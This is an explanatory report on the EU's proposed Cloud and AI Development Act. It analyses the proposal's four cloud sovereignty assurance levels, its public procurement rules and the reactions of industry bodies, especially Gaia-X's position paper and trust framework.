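# How Gaia-X and European industry responded to the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

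## The proposal, its respondents and the report of a mixed reception

On 3 June 2026, the European Commission, the European Union's executive arm, proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), a regulation that would expand data centre capacity in the EU and grade cloud services by their protection from foreign control and disruption. The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, decide on it jointly and with equal powers, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* file.

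The Commission presented the proposal as part of a European Technological Sovereignty Package. *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, lists four instruments in the package: two draft laws (this one and a second Chips Act) and two strategy papers, on open-source software and on digital technology in the energy system. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, justified the package by pointing to Europe's dependence on others for the technology behind its hospitals and power grids. A senior official who had worked on it called the launch "Tech Liberation Day", according to the American legal publication Lawfare.

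Trade associations began to respond the same day. On 12 June Gaia-X (2026), a European association that sets rules for trusted cloud and data services, welcomed the proposal and offered its own label scheme as a practical way to carry it out. On 18 June the website EU Tech Loop published a survey of the responses by Egle Markeviciute, *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception*, which the news outlet Euronews carried on 22 June. The verdicts ranged from "discriminatory" to not ambitious enough.

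### Cloud computing and foreign control

Cloud computing means renting computing resources over a network, on demand, instead of buying and running the machines. *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), Tristan Marcelin's European Parliament Research briefing for members of the Parliament, follows the EU's cybersecurity agency in sorting cloud services by what the customer gets. An infrastructure service provides processing, storage or networking, such as a virtual machine on which the customer installs its own operating system. A platform service adds tools for building and running the customer's own applications. An application service is finished software, such as an office suite or a videoconferencing program. Different companies can provide these layers. If a German firm sells an office suite that runs on machines it rents from an American one, the customer depends on both.

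AI needs the cloud to varying degrees, and a simple model may not need it at all. Training a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, takes high-performance computing, which a cloud provider can supply. Running the finished model takes less computing power. A small model can run on an ordinary computer, while a large one needs powerful servers, owned or rented. A company that did without the cloud would have to buy and maintain its own hardware for training and running its models, which would be expensive and less flexible.

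The European Commission argues in the opening memorandum of its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) that a shortage of data centres in the EU forces European businesses to send critical work through foreign hyperscalers. These are very large cloud providers, here mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together hold most of the European market.

The nationality of a cloud provider's owner can matter even to a customer whose data never leave Europe. The usual example is the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act), a United States law of 2018. It obliges a provider under US jurisdiction to answer a valid legal demand for data in its possession, custody or control, wherever the data are stored. Suppose that a Dutch city keeps its residents' files in a data centre near Amsterdam, run by the local subsidiary of a US company. American investigators can serve a warrant from a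 US court on the parent company. If the parent can retrieve the files, it cannot refuse to hand them over just because the servers are in the Netherlands.

The parent may then face conflicting legal duties, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in principle recognises a foreign court's order to hand over personal data only where an international agreement supports it. The company can contest the warrant. The city can encrypt the files with keys that only it holds, although this helps less where the provider's software has to work on readable data. The CLOUD Act's reach depends on jurisdiction and control of the data, so a European provider with enough business in the United States may come under it too, which complicates any scheme that sorts providers by their owners' country.

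A separate danger is a cut-off, in which a government uses sanctions or export controls to forbid companies under its jurisdiction from serving a particular customer or country. A public body that rents its software and storage from one such company could lose both at once. Keeping the servers in Europe would not prevent this if the service depended on licences, updates or administrators abroad. The Commission names both risks in its memorandum. It also maintains that the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, the arrangement for transferring personal data across the Atlantic, does not eliminate them, because the Commission's concept of sovereignty includes the ability to keep operating.

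### The three parts of the proposal

One part of the proposal would have the Commission and member states jointly run research and innovation initiatives on energy-efficient computing, European autonomy across the layers of the cloud, and advanced AI. Another aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, with faster permits in data centre acceleration zones and support for selected strategic projects. The remaining part would create a single sovereignty framework. National authorities would recognise cloud services at one of four Union assurance levels, and each member state would assess which public-sector activities need which level.

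Much of the disagreement in June arose because respondents were judging different parts of the proposal. EUDCA (2026), the European Data Centre Association, welcomed it in a statement about permits, strategic projects and energy efficiency, and did not discuss the four levels. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026), CCIA Europe attacks the sovereignty framework but endorses the tripling of capacity. Counting the first response as "for" and the second as "against" is accurate but hides the point on which they agree.

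### Who the respondents are

Positions on the sovereignty framework follow commercial interest fairly closely, with some exceptions among the German associations.

The German and French governments launched Gaia-X in 2020, and it now brings together companies, governments and research institutions "from Europe and beyond". The association produces specifications, rules and a framework for verifying that services follow them. It sells no computing capacity, but it does have a product to promote here, because the Gaia-X Label, its graded mark for cloud services, would become more valuable if European authorities relied on it.

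CISPE, an association of cloud infrastructure providers in Europe, also has a stake in the proposal. It runs its own sovereignty framework, and in *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026) it asks member states to recognise independently audited industry frameworks of that kind. Its European members compete with the hyperscalers for public contracts.

Nextcloud and SUSE are individual companies with German roots that sell open-source software. Nextcloud makes programs for storing files and working on documents together, including a public-sector collaboration platform it offers with the IT company Bechtle. It competes with Microsoft's office products. SUSE sells business versions of the Linux operating system and related infrastructure software. In *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, SUSE says that the proposal matches much of its own idea of sovereignty and that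 it will judge the final law by whether it includes a binding "Open Source First" rule. Stricter rules for public buyers would bring both companies customers.

Eurosmart represents the digital security industry. Its members are makers of secure chips and smart cards, and laboratories that evaluate such products, so they have a direct interest in how the EU certifies security.

EUDCA's members include European and international data centre operators as well as equipment suppliers and national associations. Operators can earn from a new data centre whether the tenant is a European or an American cloud company, which may be why the association commented at length on permits but did not mention ownership.

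Among German associations, Bitkom represents the whole digital economy, including German subsidiaries of US companies, and eco represents the internet industry, from hosting firms to network operators. Bitkom's *Cloud AI Development Act* welcomes the proposal and asks for refinements. eco (2026) was much less enthusiastic and warned against excluding providers by origin, but it issued its statement before the Commission presented the proposal and relied on press reports of a draft. Its criticism of "politically motivated whitelists" is therefore better evidence about eco's principles than about the published articles.

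CCIA Europe is the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a Washington trade body whose members have long included Amazon and Google. CCIA lists Nscale, a British builder of AI data centres, and Airbnb among its recent recruits in Europe. BSA, the Business Software Alliance, represents makers of business software worldwide, and its members have included Microsoft and Oracle. BSA (2026) shares the Commission's concern about dependence and continuity of service but objects to judging providers by their ownership. Many members of these two associations would fall under the proposal's definition of third-country control, which is control of a provider by a person, company or state outside the EU.

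The objection reached telecommunications ministers within a week, on the eve of their Council meeting. Business groups representing companies from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and other countries raised it in CCIA's *Joint statement by international industry associations* (2026).

| Date in June 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | The Commission publishes the proposal |
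| 3 | CCIA Europe calls it discriminatory; BSA backs the aim and disputes the means |
| 3 | eco warns against isolation, on the basis of a reported draft |
| 3 | SUSE approves of much of it and asks for a binding open-source rule |
| 4 | CISPE sees a step forward with loopholes |
| 5 | EUDCA welcomes the data centre measures |
| 8 | International business associations write to ministers |
| 12 | Gaia-X welcomes the proposal |
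| 18 | EU Tech Loop publishes Markeviciute's article |
| 22 | Euronews carries the article |

### The Euronews article as a source

Markeviciute's June article on Euronews first appeared on EU Tech Loop, and Euronews shares it under an agreement, according to a note at the foot. The byline reads "EU Tech Loop via Euronews", but a reader could easily take the article for Euronews's own reporting. When Euronews (2025) carried an earlier EU Tech Loop piece, on consumer law, it added a notice that the opinions were the author's and did not represent its editorial position, but the June article has no such notice.

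Cision's media directory profile, *EU Tech Loop*, describes the outlet as independent, launched in 2024 and "powered by Consumer Choice Center Europe". The article's author works for the same organisation as Head of Digital & Innovation Policy, according to the Consumer Choice Center's *Eglė Markevičiūtė* page. She was previously a deputy minister of economy and innovation in Lithuania and, from 2017 to 2020, a registered lobbyist. The article does not mention the Consumer Choice Center.

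The Consumer Choice Center is an advocacy group that campaigns against what it regards as overregulation. Its *About Us* page lists the digital industry among its past and present funders, along with nicotine, alcohol, energy, banking and others, and states that funders have no influence on editorial decisions. In *Addicted to the algorithm*, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) name Google and Meta as funders and argue that EU Tech Loop's articles on Euronews closely echo the talking points of large technology companies. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and their report concerned a different law. The Business and Human Rights Centre, in *Consumer Choice Center Europe did not respond*, records that it invited the organisation to answer the report and received no reply. If the funding claim is right, Google, one of the three hyperscalers that the proposal most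 affects, helps to fund the organisation behind the article.

That is a reason to check the article, and much of it holds up. Markeviciute's quotations from CCIA Europe appear in the association's press release. The five respondents she cites disagree with one another, so "mixed" is a fair description. CCIA Europe rejects the sovereignty framework, while a Polish technology lawyer wants risks weighed case by case and more left to member states. Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish member of the European Parliament, supports stronger sovereignty for uses that touch national security but wants less sensitive areas to be open to foreign investment. Aura Salla, a Finnish member, asks for a more centralised assessment of dependencies, and Nextcloud wants to extend the rules to the private sector.

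The article's choice of respondents is harder to defend. None of the five simply welcomes the proposal, although EUDCA and Gaia-X had both done so before 18 June. CISPE had also published its verdict by then, and the article cites no European provider of cloud infrastructure, the kind of business that the sovereignty framework would most obviously help. The article also fails to correct CCIA Europe's claim that non-EU vendors "would be unable to meet by default" the sovereignty levels. Markeviciute later writes that the two lower levels permit foreign ownership, so the claim can apply at most to the upper two.

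Her own criticism appears in the line under the headline, where she calls the proposal "intrusive market engineering", and again in the second half, among the descriptions of the articles. There she predicts, without citing a source, that new compliance duties could turn the 12-month limit on permits into a "meaningless goalpost". EUDCA, whose members have to obtain such permits, took the opposite view, saying that the acceleration zones address one of the main barriers to building, though it too wanted more clarity about timelines. Neither she nor EUDCA gave figures. Marcelin's November briefing is a safer guide to who stood where. He found support among several EU stakeholders and charges of discrimination coming mostly from outside the EU, a wording that allows for exceptions such as the German association eco.

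CCIA Europe predicts that the proposal would push international providers out of parts of the European market. Lauwereys (2026), in *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech*, reported that by 1 July CISPE was warning that the proposal would increase dependence on US technology, because most independent European providers could not meet its conditions. These forecasts point in opposite directions, and each comes from a body whose members have contracts at stake, so the statements are better evidence of what each organisation wants than of what the proposal would do. The legal text can establish what a public buyer would have to do, but not how many services would qualify. Existing label schemes offer some evidence of that number, because they show how many services have passed a comparable test. Market figures measure present dependence, and the papers of the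 Parliament and the Council record which requests lawmakers took up.

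## The legal text: four assurance levels and the rules for public buyers

Under the sovereignty framework, a provider would need its service recognised at one of the four Union assurance levels to sell to public bodies or EU institutions, but could still serve private customers without recognition. Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, a commentary by Belgian procurement lawyers, notes that the rules would apply whatever a contract's value, which is unusual in EU procurement law. Public undertakings in the utilities sector would be exempt.

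The criteria for the levels are in Annex II of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The Commission would review the criteria at least every 18 months. After the Act is adopted, it could amend them without a new law by using a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within two months.

### The criteria

| Condition | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
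|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Provider's own assessment | Outside audit | Outside audit | Outside audit |
| Ownership | Third-country control allowed, with a guarantee about the reporting of software flaws | Third-country control allowed, with safeguards against access, disruption and foreign sanctions | No third-country control, except from an associated third country | No third-country control |
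| Location of customer data | EU, unless the public body explicitly requires otherwise | Same as level 1 | Same as level 1 | EU without exception for data rated sensitive |
| Staff | No rule on location or nationality; support from outside the EU allowed with controls | In the EU; EU citizens if the public body asks | EU citizens in the EU, with security clearance where appropriate | Same as level 3 |
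| Cybersecurity | Compliance with "state-of-the-art" standards | European certificate, at least "substantial" | Same as level 2 | European certificate, "high" |
| Use of data for AI training | No rule | Not for AI systems that a third country, or an entity established in one, operates | Same as level 2 | Same as level 2 |
| Software supply chain | No general rule | Full list of components; code audits and an exit plan for third-country software | Same as level 2 | Full list of components; no effective third-country control over their development |
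| Subcontractors covered | Direct contractors that help to deliver the service | Same as level 1 | Only direct contractors that may need classified or sensitive information | Almost the same as level 3 |

A service at a higher level would also have to meet every criterion of the levels below it. The European cybersecurity certificate does not exist yet because the EU has not adopted the scheme for it. Until it does, national certificates would count. Where a country has none, the provider would have to show that it meets the highest standards under EU law.

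Third-country control separates level 2 from level 3. The proposal takes its definition of control from the EU's 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which defines it as the ability to exercise a decisive influence over a company, directly or through intermediaries. In Annex III, an indicative list of evidence for auditors, the European Commission asks them to trace every holder of at least 5% of the capital or votes up to the ultimate owner, and to examine vetoes and rights to appoint directors. Loans and very long supply agreements can also amount to control if they give an outsider similar power over management and resources. A company with only European shareholders could therefore count as under third-country control if it depended heavily enough on an American supplier.

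A provider under third-country control could still reach level 2, but it would have to show that its owner cannot restrict, interrupt or degrade the service, access customer data, or make the provider apply foreign sanctions that have no basis in EU or national law. In the CLOUD Act example of the Dutch city, auditors would look for evidence that the European subsidiary is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request for data, and a promise by its American parent to contest warrants would not be enough.

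It is uncertain whether any US-owned service could pass. In recital 48, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Commission states that the special versions providers have launched in response to sovereignty concerns leave the core problems unsolved. It does not rule out that a future version could solve them, so auditors and national authorities would have to decide. For any provider under third-country control, Annex III lists proof that the Commission has approved the owner's country, although Annex II requires this approval only for level 3. Read strictly, Annex III would exclude US-owned services from level 2. The better reading is that it would not, because Annex II contains the binding criteria.

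### The wording on AI training and subcontractors

Levels 2, 3 and 4 have the same criterion on AI training. Nobody may use "the data generated by using the audited service" to "train or fine-tune any AI system operated by a third country" or by "a legal entity established in a third-country", and the data "are not transferred outside the Union in any case".

This wording refers to where the operator of the AI system is established, whereas the ownership criterion is about who controls the provider. The Irish subsidiary of a US company is established in the EU, so on a literal reading it could train its own AI system on a level 2 customer's data as long as the data stayed in the EU. A European provider could do the same. Annex III is stricter because it requires contract terms that rule out using the data for service improvements, model enhancements or any other secondary purpose, whoever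 operates the system.

It is also unclear whether the criterion covers files that a customer uploads, because using the service did not generate them. Annex III refers to data "processed or generated", which would include them. Two rules conflict on telemetry, the technical data that a service records about its own use. The general rule on data location lets a public body order a transfer outside the EU at levels 2 and 3, but the AI criterion forbids such transfers in all cases.

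For levels 1 and 2, Annex II defines subcontractors as "third parties that have a direct contractual relationship" with the provider and that contribute to delivering the service. This excludes a subcontractor's own subcontractors. Level 3 adds the condition that they "may require access to classified or sensitive information", and level 4 uses almost the same wording. The ban on third-country control at levels 3 and 4 would therefore not cover a direct contractor that never needs such information. It would still have to meet the level 2 criteria, which means being established in the EU and, if it is under third-country control, having the safeguards described above.

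The rule for technical support is stricter. At levels 3 and 4, no company under third-country control could provide it, at any tier of subcontracting. Support staff would have to be EU residents. Another criterion requires all personnel involved in the service to be EU citizens, and Annex III includes customer support in that group. An engineer living in Berlin with only Brazilian citizenship would therefore meet the residency rule but not the citizenship rule.

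### Software, hardware and AI models

At levels 2 and 3, a provider could run software from a third country but would have to list every component, block remote features that could disrupt the service, allow source-code audits of the security-relevant parts and keep a plan for switching to alternatives. At level 4, it would have to show that no third country, and no company established in one, has effective control over the design, development, maintenance and evolution of the components. Effective control includes the power to influence security fixes and a component's long-term future.

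The criteria do not cover hardware at any level, so American-designed chips would not count against a service. They do not cover AI models either. Remote access to an AI system counts as a cloud service, but recital 10 excludes the system itself and its underlying model. A level 3 grade would therefore describe how a provider hosts a chatbot but not who built it.

### From application to recognition

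For level 1, the provider would assess its own service, publish an EU statement of conformity and send it with the evidence to the national authority in the country of its main establishment. If the provider is a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME), every member state would have to accept its statement automatically.

For levels 2 to 4, the provider would first pay for an independent audit. The auditor could not have sold the provider related services in the previous 12 months or audited it under these rules in the previous ten years, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. If the audit opinion was positive, the provider could apply to the national authority. The provider would then have to submit the audit to the same auditor or a different one for review every year.

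The authority would have 60 days to examine the evidence, and could normally suspend that period for up to 30 days to ask for more. If it intended to recognise the service, it would send a draft decision to the authorities of the other member states, which would have another 60 days to object. An authority that still disagreed could refer the case to the Commission for a binding decision. Recognition would be valid across the EU and, without objections or suspensions, would take up to about four months after the authority accepted the application.

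The national authority that recognised the service would then enter it in a central public repository maintained by the Commission, where buyers could look up eligible services. Revocations would stay visible there for five years. It is unclear who would register an SME's level 1 service, since no authority decides on it.

Only the country where a provider has its main establishment could enforce the rules against that provider. Authorities elsewhere could ask that country to investigate, and it would have to report back within two months, not counting time spent waiting for further information. Member states would set the penalties, and customers could claim compensation for damage.

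### The exception for associated third countries

Article 18 would let the Commission open level 3 to providers controlled from a particular non-EU country. The country would have to meet all of these conditions:

- It has an EU adequacy decision, a formal finding that it protects personal data to a standard comparable with the EU's.
- It has no measures giving it control over a provider in a way that conflicts with EU rules on lawful access to non-personal data.
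- It has no measures to make a provider degrade or interrupt a service, or apply sanctions that have no basis in EU or national law.
- It does not impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology by the provider.
- It keeps its market open to EU cloud services and gives EU-controlled providers equivalent access to its public contracts.

The Commission would make this decision with a committee of member-state representatives, and would have to amend, suspend or repeal it if the country stopped meeting the conditions. Each provider would still have to pass an audit, which would cover the safeguards that level 2 requires of companies under third-country control. Annex II cites Article 19 as the basis for the exception, but this must be a mistake, because Article 19 concerns self-assessment.

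The proposal names no country. While preparing it, the European Commission discussed its options with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, among others. The United States would have difficulty qualifying under the present wording. The EU's adequacy decision for the United States covers only companies that join the Data Privacy Framework, and the Commission would have to consider that limitation under recital 61. Some US sanctions also bind the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

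### Risk assessments and public-order activities

Each member state would have to carry out a risk assessment within one year of the law's entry into force and repeat it every two years, or sooner if necessary. EU institutions would do the same for themselves. The assessments would identify public-order activities and assign each one level 2, 3 or 4.

A public-order activity is a public-sector activity that the assessment finds to contribute to preserving public order, a term the proposal does not define. The activity must also belong to a sector covered by NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, such as energy, transport, health or water, or to national security, internal security, external borders, defence, justice or law enforcement. Assessors would have to consider at least the sensitivity and volume of the data and the harm that unlawful foreign access or an interruption could cause.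 The European Commission expects that most public services would not need the highest levels. WSGR Data Advisor, an American law firm's blog, gives event management, tourism marketing and general administration as examples of work that could stay at level 1.

The Commission would prescribe the method and templates. Member states would report their results within three months and say where they had departed from the method, and the Commission could then impose a different level. On its blog Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington nevertheless expects significant differences between countries. That is plausible, because the Commission would not be required to correct assessments.

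### What a public body could buy

Under Article 30, public bodies without public-order activities would have to use services recognised at level 1 or higher. Contracting authorities with such activities could buy only services at level 2, 3 or 4. The article refers to authorities "whose activities have been identified", so it is unclear whether a hospital with one public-order activity would need higher-level services for everything it does. The article also does not state that the authority must buy services at the level the assessment assigned, though Recital 64 suggests this by referring to "the appropriate level of assurance".

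If an assessment required a move to another service, the public body would have a "reasonable transition period" of at most 12 months. Its length would depend partly on technical feasibility, continuity of service and data portability. Eubelius describes the deadline itself as subject to these factors, but the words "shall not exceed 12 months" point to a fixed limit. The article does not specify when the period begins.

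An authority could buy a service without recognition "on an exceptional basis and where duly justified" in any one of three cases:

- No service in the repository can meet the need and no reasonable alternative exists, provided that the authority did not cause the problem by drawing up its specifications too narrowly.
- The authority held a similar procurement within the previous year and received no suitable tenders or participants.
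- Compliance would force it to buy at disproportionate cost.

The proposal sets no threshold for disproportionate cost. Eubelius contrasts this with the proposed Industrial Accelerator Act, under which a cost difference of more than 25% would be presumed disproportionate. Eubelius also expects losing competitors to challenge authorities that rely on the exemption. As worded, the exemptions do not require an authority that needs level 4 and finds nothing suitable to look for a service at level 3 before buying one with no recognition at all.

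The first months could be difficult because several deadlines coincide. The regulation would start to apply one year after it enters into force, which is also the deadline for member states to finish their first risk assessments and designate their national authorities. The duty to use level 1 would therefore begin before most large providers could complete the recognition procedure. Only SMEs, which would be recognised automatically, could be ready on the first day. Inside Global Tech predicts that public authorities may hesitate to move to the cloud while the assessments are under way.

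### Award criteria, small firms and open source

The assurance levels determine which services a public body may consider, and Article 32 would affect the choice among them. Contracting authorities buying innovative cloud services or AI systems would have to give credit for a bidder's contribution to a European cloud and AI ecosystem. They would look at European software and hardware in the supply chain, technology developed in the EU, innovation that strengthens security of supply, and computing, storage and networking components designed or made in the EU. Article 32 would therefore take account of hardware, which plays no part in the levels.

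These criteria would have to be "ancillary and not decisive", and recital 67 suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120. Eubelius objects that even this weight can decide an award. If one bidder earns 92 of the other 105 points and 3 for European added value, and its rival earns 86 and 12, the rival wins by 98 to 95 despite its lower score on the other criteria. An authority cannot prevent this in advance because it does not know how far apart the bids will be.

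Article 33 would have member states aim to award at least 25% of their procurement of cloud services and AI systems to innovative SMEs. Recital 68 applies the 25% only to innovation procurement, but refers to SMEs in general. Neither passage specifies whether the 25% is a share of the number of contracts or of their value. Member states would have to include plans for reaching the objective in their national strategies and report every year on how SMEs fared, but the article sets no penalty for missing it.

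Article 41 has "open source first" in its heading, but it would only require the EU and its member states to take measures to "encourage" public bodies to use open standards and open-source components, taking account of security, cost and other objective criteria. Public buyers could still choose proprietary software, so the article falls short of the binding rule that SUSE requested.

### Private companies

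Article 31 would allow, but not generally require, private companies in sectors that NIS2 classes as highly critical, such as energy, banking and health, to carry out similar assessments of their own cloud use. In specific circumstances, and after consulting member states, the Commission could use a delegated act to require assessments from such companies and prescribe measures to reduce the risks, without a new legislative proposal. The Commission also expects companies in regulated industries to copy public-sector requirements voluntarily.

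### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a town library needs a catalogue system, a hospital needs storage for patient records and a defence ministry needs a platform for operational planning. We assume that the library's work is not a public-order activity, the hospital's country assigns patient records either level 2 or level 3, and the ministry needs level 4. The last assumption fits Article 29, which would require the Commission's method to specify how states use the highest level for the most critical activities, including defence.

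The three interested suppliers are the EU subsidiary of a US hyperscaler, an EU-owned firm that resells US software it runs under licence in its own data centres, and an EU-owned provider with its own software. All three keep their data and staff in the EU, but each would still have to complete the recognition procedure.

| Supplier | Library, level 1 | Hospital, level 2 | Hospital, level 3 | Ministry, level 4 |
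|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hyperscaler's EU subsidiary | Eligible | Possible, if its safeguards pass the audit | Excluded, unless the US becomes an associated third country | Excluded |
| EU-owned reseller of US technology | Eligible | Eligible, with code audits and an exit plan | Probably eligible, depending on its ties to the US company | Excluded, if the US company controls the software's development |
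| EU provider with its own software | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible, if no third-country entity controls the components |

The library could choose any of them. If the hyperscaler's subsidiary won, level 1 would require it to keep the data in Europe but not to block a US warrant, so US authorities could still demand readers' data under the CLOUD Act.

The national assessment could decide whether the hyperscaler may bid for the hospital's contract. Two hospitals with identical records in different member states could have different suppliers to choose from unless the Commission intervened.

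The reseller's eligibility is least certain at level 3. Annex II allows licensed third-country software at that level, and a note in Annex III says that joint ventures with third-country companies "can qualify for this level". The note does not name the level but follows a passage about level 3. However, an important long-term licence agreement could count as third-country control if the two companies also had structural links. The American company might also qualify as a subcontractor, because it has a direct contract with the reseller and its software helps to deliver the service. It would then have to be established in the EU.

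The answer is even harder to determine if the reseller rents the hyperscaler's machines instead of running its own. The hyperscaler would then be a direct contractor, but if the hospital encrypted its records and kept the keys, the hyperscaler might never need access to sensitive information and so might fall outside the level 3 definition. Annex III counts against this arrangement, because it requires evidence that third parties which do not meet the conditions cannot make customer data unavailable without authorisation, and the hyperscaler could always switch off its machines.

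Even the European provider could have trouble meeting level 4. Most cloud software contains open-source components, and organisations based in the United States maintain some of the most widely used ones. Annex II has a separate criterion for open-source software but does not exempt it from the ban on effective third-country control. An auditor would have to decide whether an American foundation controls a project it coordinates, given that anyone may copy the code and continue developing it independently.

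## Gaia-X's statement and position paper

Gaia-X set out its view of the proposal in the press release of 12 June and in a longer position paper, *Why the Cloud and AI Development Act Needs Trust, Governance and Interoperability*. In the release, Gaia-X welcomes the common sovereignty framework, the rules for public buyers and the Cloud and AI Leadership Initiatives (joint research and innovation programmes). It also mentions the goal of tripling data centre capacity, but neither text discusses permits or energy.

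Gaia-X believes Europe still lacks a "practical trust and interoperability layer". In its position paper, it argues that data centres and chips will not be enough to spread the use of AI, because organisations will not share data unless they can check who they are dealing with and which rules apply. It gives the examples of a doctor in Warsaw who needs a patient's information from a hospital in Lyon, and a small Bavarian manufacturer that wants to share production data with a logistics firm in Rotterdam without losing control of its intellectual property.

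These examples go well beyond the sovereignty framework. The four Union assurance levels would describe how well the Lyon hospital's storage is protected from foreign control, but they would not establish whether the person asking for the file is a doctor or which parts of it she may see. Much of what Gaia-X offers concerns this second problem, the exchange of data between organisations.

### How the layer would work

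The layer uses verifiable credentials, a standard format for digital statements that a computer can read and whose origin it can check. Suppose a company sells storage to hospitals and wants to show that it keeps customers' files in the EU. It writes a self-description, a file with a defined field for each claim, such as its registration number or the country of each data centre, and signs it with a private cryptographic key. A trust service provider, a firm that verifies identities, has already issued a digital certificate linking that key to the company. Christoph Strnadl, Gaia-X's chief technology officer, told the software news site InfoQ (2026) that participants can obtain their identities and certificates by different methods and under different standards.

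The company then submits the file to a Gaia-X Digital Clearing House, one of a network of services that run the association's checks. The software checks that the signature matches the file, that an accepted trust service provider vouched for the signer, and that the entries satisfy the rules. Software cannot verify some claims, such as those about a building, so these also need an outside assessor, who examines the evidence and signs a separate statement. If the file passes, the clearing house issues its own signed credential.

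The hospital's purchasing system can verify that credential automatically. It checks the signature with the clearing house's public key, confirms that the credential hasn't expired and the issuer hasn't revoked it, and compares the entries with the hospital's requirements. The signature check fails if anyone has changed even one character since the clearing house signed.

A valid signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has altered it, but not that the statement is true. If the storage company misreports the location of a backup site and no assessor notices, the hospital's system will accept the false claim.

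The same limit applies to Gaia-X's larger promise of continuous, automated compliance. Its media relations manager, Robert Stefan Goia, describes a move to this from manual checks and "point-in-time certification" in *Europe has defined digital sovereignty. Now it must execute it*, a blog post that names the proposed Act. Automation is realistic for facts that software can read, such as whether a cybersecurity certificate has expired, but much less so for third-country control, because somebody has to read a loan or long supply contract to decide whether it gives an American company decisive influence over a provider. A credential could record that person's conclusion and make it easy to look up, but the judgement would be no more recent than the last review.

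Credentials would also duplicate part of the proposal, because the Commission's central repository would already let a buyer look up whether a service has level 3 recognition. They would be more useful for questions the grade leaves open. At level 2, for example, a public body may ask for staff who are EU citizens, and a buyer could search for services with a signed statement that their staff meet this requirement. Credentials could also help when a service combines several suppliers, since each could provide one for its own part.

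Gaia-X has designed the system so that others can add rules. In the InfoQ article, Gaia-X's chief operating officer, Roland Fadrany, calls this "bring your own rules". The 2025 Danube release introduced extensions for particular sectors and regions. In principle, somebody could write the criteria for the four Union assurance levels as one of these extensions. The position paper does not include such an extension, or even a table matching the three levels of the Gaia-X Label to the proposal's four.

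### Interdependence and ownership

The press release's central argument came from Ulrich Ahle, then Gaia-X's chief executive, who said that European digital sovereignty "will not be built by isolation, but by trusted interdependence". In this model, organisations keep control of their data while working with outside partners under rules they can verify. Ahle added that the proposal provides the policy direction and Gaia-X "the practical framework".

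Part of the case for interdependence is that a customer who can leave a supplier is less exposed to it. Gaia-X makes this point in its response to a Franco-German paper on digital sovereignty. It endorses open standards, migration paths and the use of several vendors to reduce lock-in, and maintains that sovereignty is "not only about ownership". In *Gaia-X Lives*, a commentary answering critics who had declared the project dead, Ahle defends the participation of large US cloud providers on similar grounds. He writes that Gaia-X excludes nobody, but that participants must comply with European data protection law, be transparent about how they process data and guarantee that customers can take their data elsewhere.

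*Europe's Digital Sovereignty*, an article by Gutiérrez for the association's magazine, adds an economic argument. Gutiérrez sees Europe's strength in industries such as manufacturing, energy and healthcare, whose data remain locked inside individual companies. Common rules would let these companies build AI services together, and small suppliers could take part without owning infrastructure on the scale of a hyperscaler. If that is right, Europe would lose partners by closing its market, and the data would remain locked inside those companies.

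The European Commission's Joint Research Centre takes a similar position, defining digital sovereignty as a capacity for strategic independence that remains open and connected to global networks.

Of the two dangers behind the proposal, the argument is stronger against a cut-off ordered by a foreign government than against a foreign warrant for data. A public body with portable data and a second supplier ready can recover from a cut-off if it also has a current copy somewhere the first supplier cannot block. Portability does not protect data from a warrant, however. A US-owned provider could follow every Gaia-X rule on transparency and data transfer and still have to give American investigators a file it can retrieve. The customer would understand the risk better but would still be exposed to it. The ban on third-country control at levels 3 and 4 addresses this exposure.

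Gaia-X does not take a position on that ban in either June text. It welcomes the four levels as a whole and says its mission is partly to reduce dependence on "third-country providers and non-EU control points", but it rejects isolation. CISPE and CCIA Europe could each agree with part of this position. Gaia-X also does not comment on the Article 18 exception for associated third countries, although its stance on trusted partners seems to favour a workable one. Its silence may reflect its membership, which the position paper puts at more than 200 organisations "from across Europe and beyond". The association is also expanding abroad. According to Gaia-X (2026), members approved an advisory board with representatives from Canada, Korea, Japan, the Caribbean and Brazil at its general assembly on 16 June.

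Gaia-X's openness to non-EU companies has caused trouble before. In an interview published by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, the interviewee defends admitting these companies and says that competition rules required it. The interviewee says the mistake was to let lobbies inside and outside the association "remove or dilute requirements". Any scheme whose rules depend on agreement among the companies it grades would face a similar risk.

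### What Gaia-X asks for

The position paper makes few requests, all of them general. Gaia-X wants the criteria at each assurance level to be "clear, auditable and consistently enforced". It warns that ambiguity at the lower levels could lead to sovereignty washing, which means marketing a service as sovereign while it remains dependent on foreign control. It also wants interoperability to cover the assurance schemes and the signals buyers use to compare services.

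Neither text cites an article, recital or annex, or suggests replacement wording. This makes the requests hard to oppose but also hard to act on, because even a member of the Parliament who agreed with all of them would not know which amendments to table.

The legal text gives grounds for the concern about the lower levels. A provider assessing itself at level 1 would have a lot of room to interpret the "state-of-the-art" cybersecurity requirement. Gaia-X could have asked for spot checks of level 1 statements, or asked the Commission to resolve the contradiction between Annexes II and III over US-owned providers at level 2.

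Consistent enforcement is also difficult, since a strict authority might have to rely on a lenient one in the provider's home country. Other authorities' right to object before recognition would help at levels 2 to 4 but would not cover a small firm's level 1 statement. Gaia-X does not say whether it finds this arrangement sufficient.

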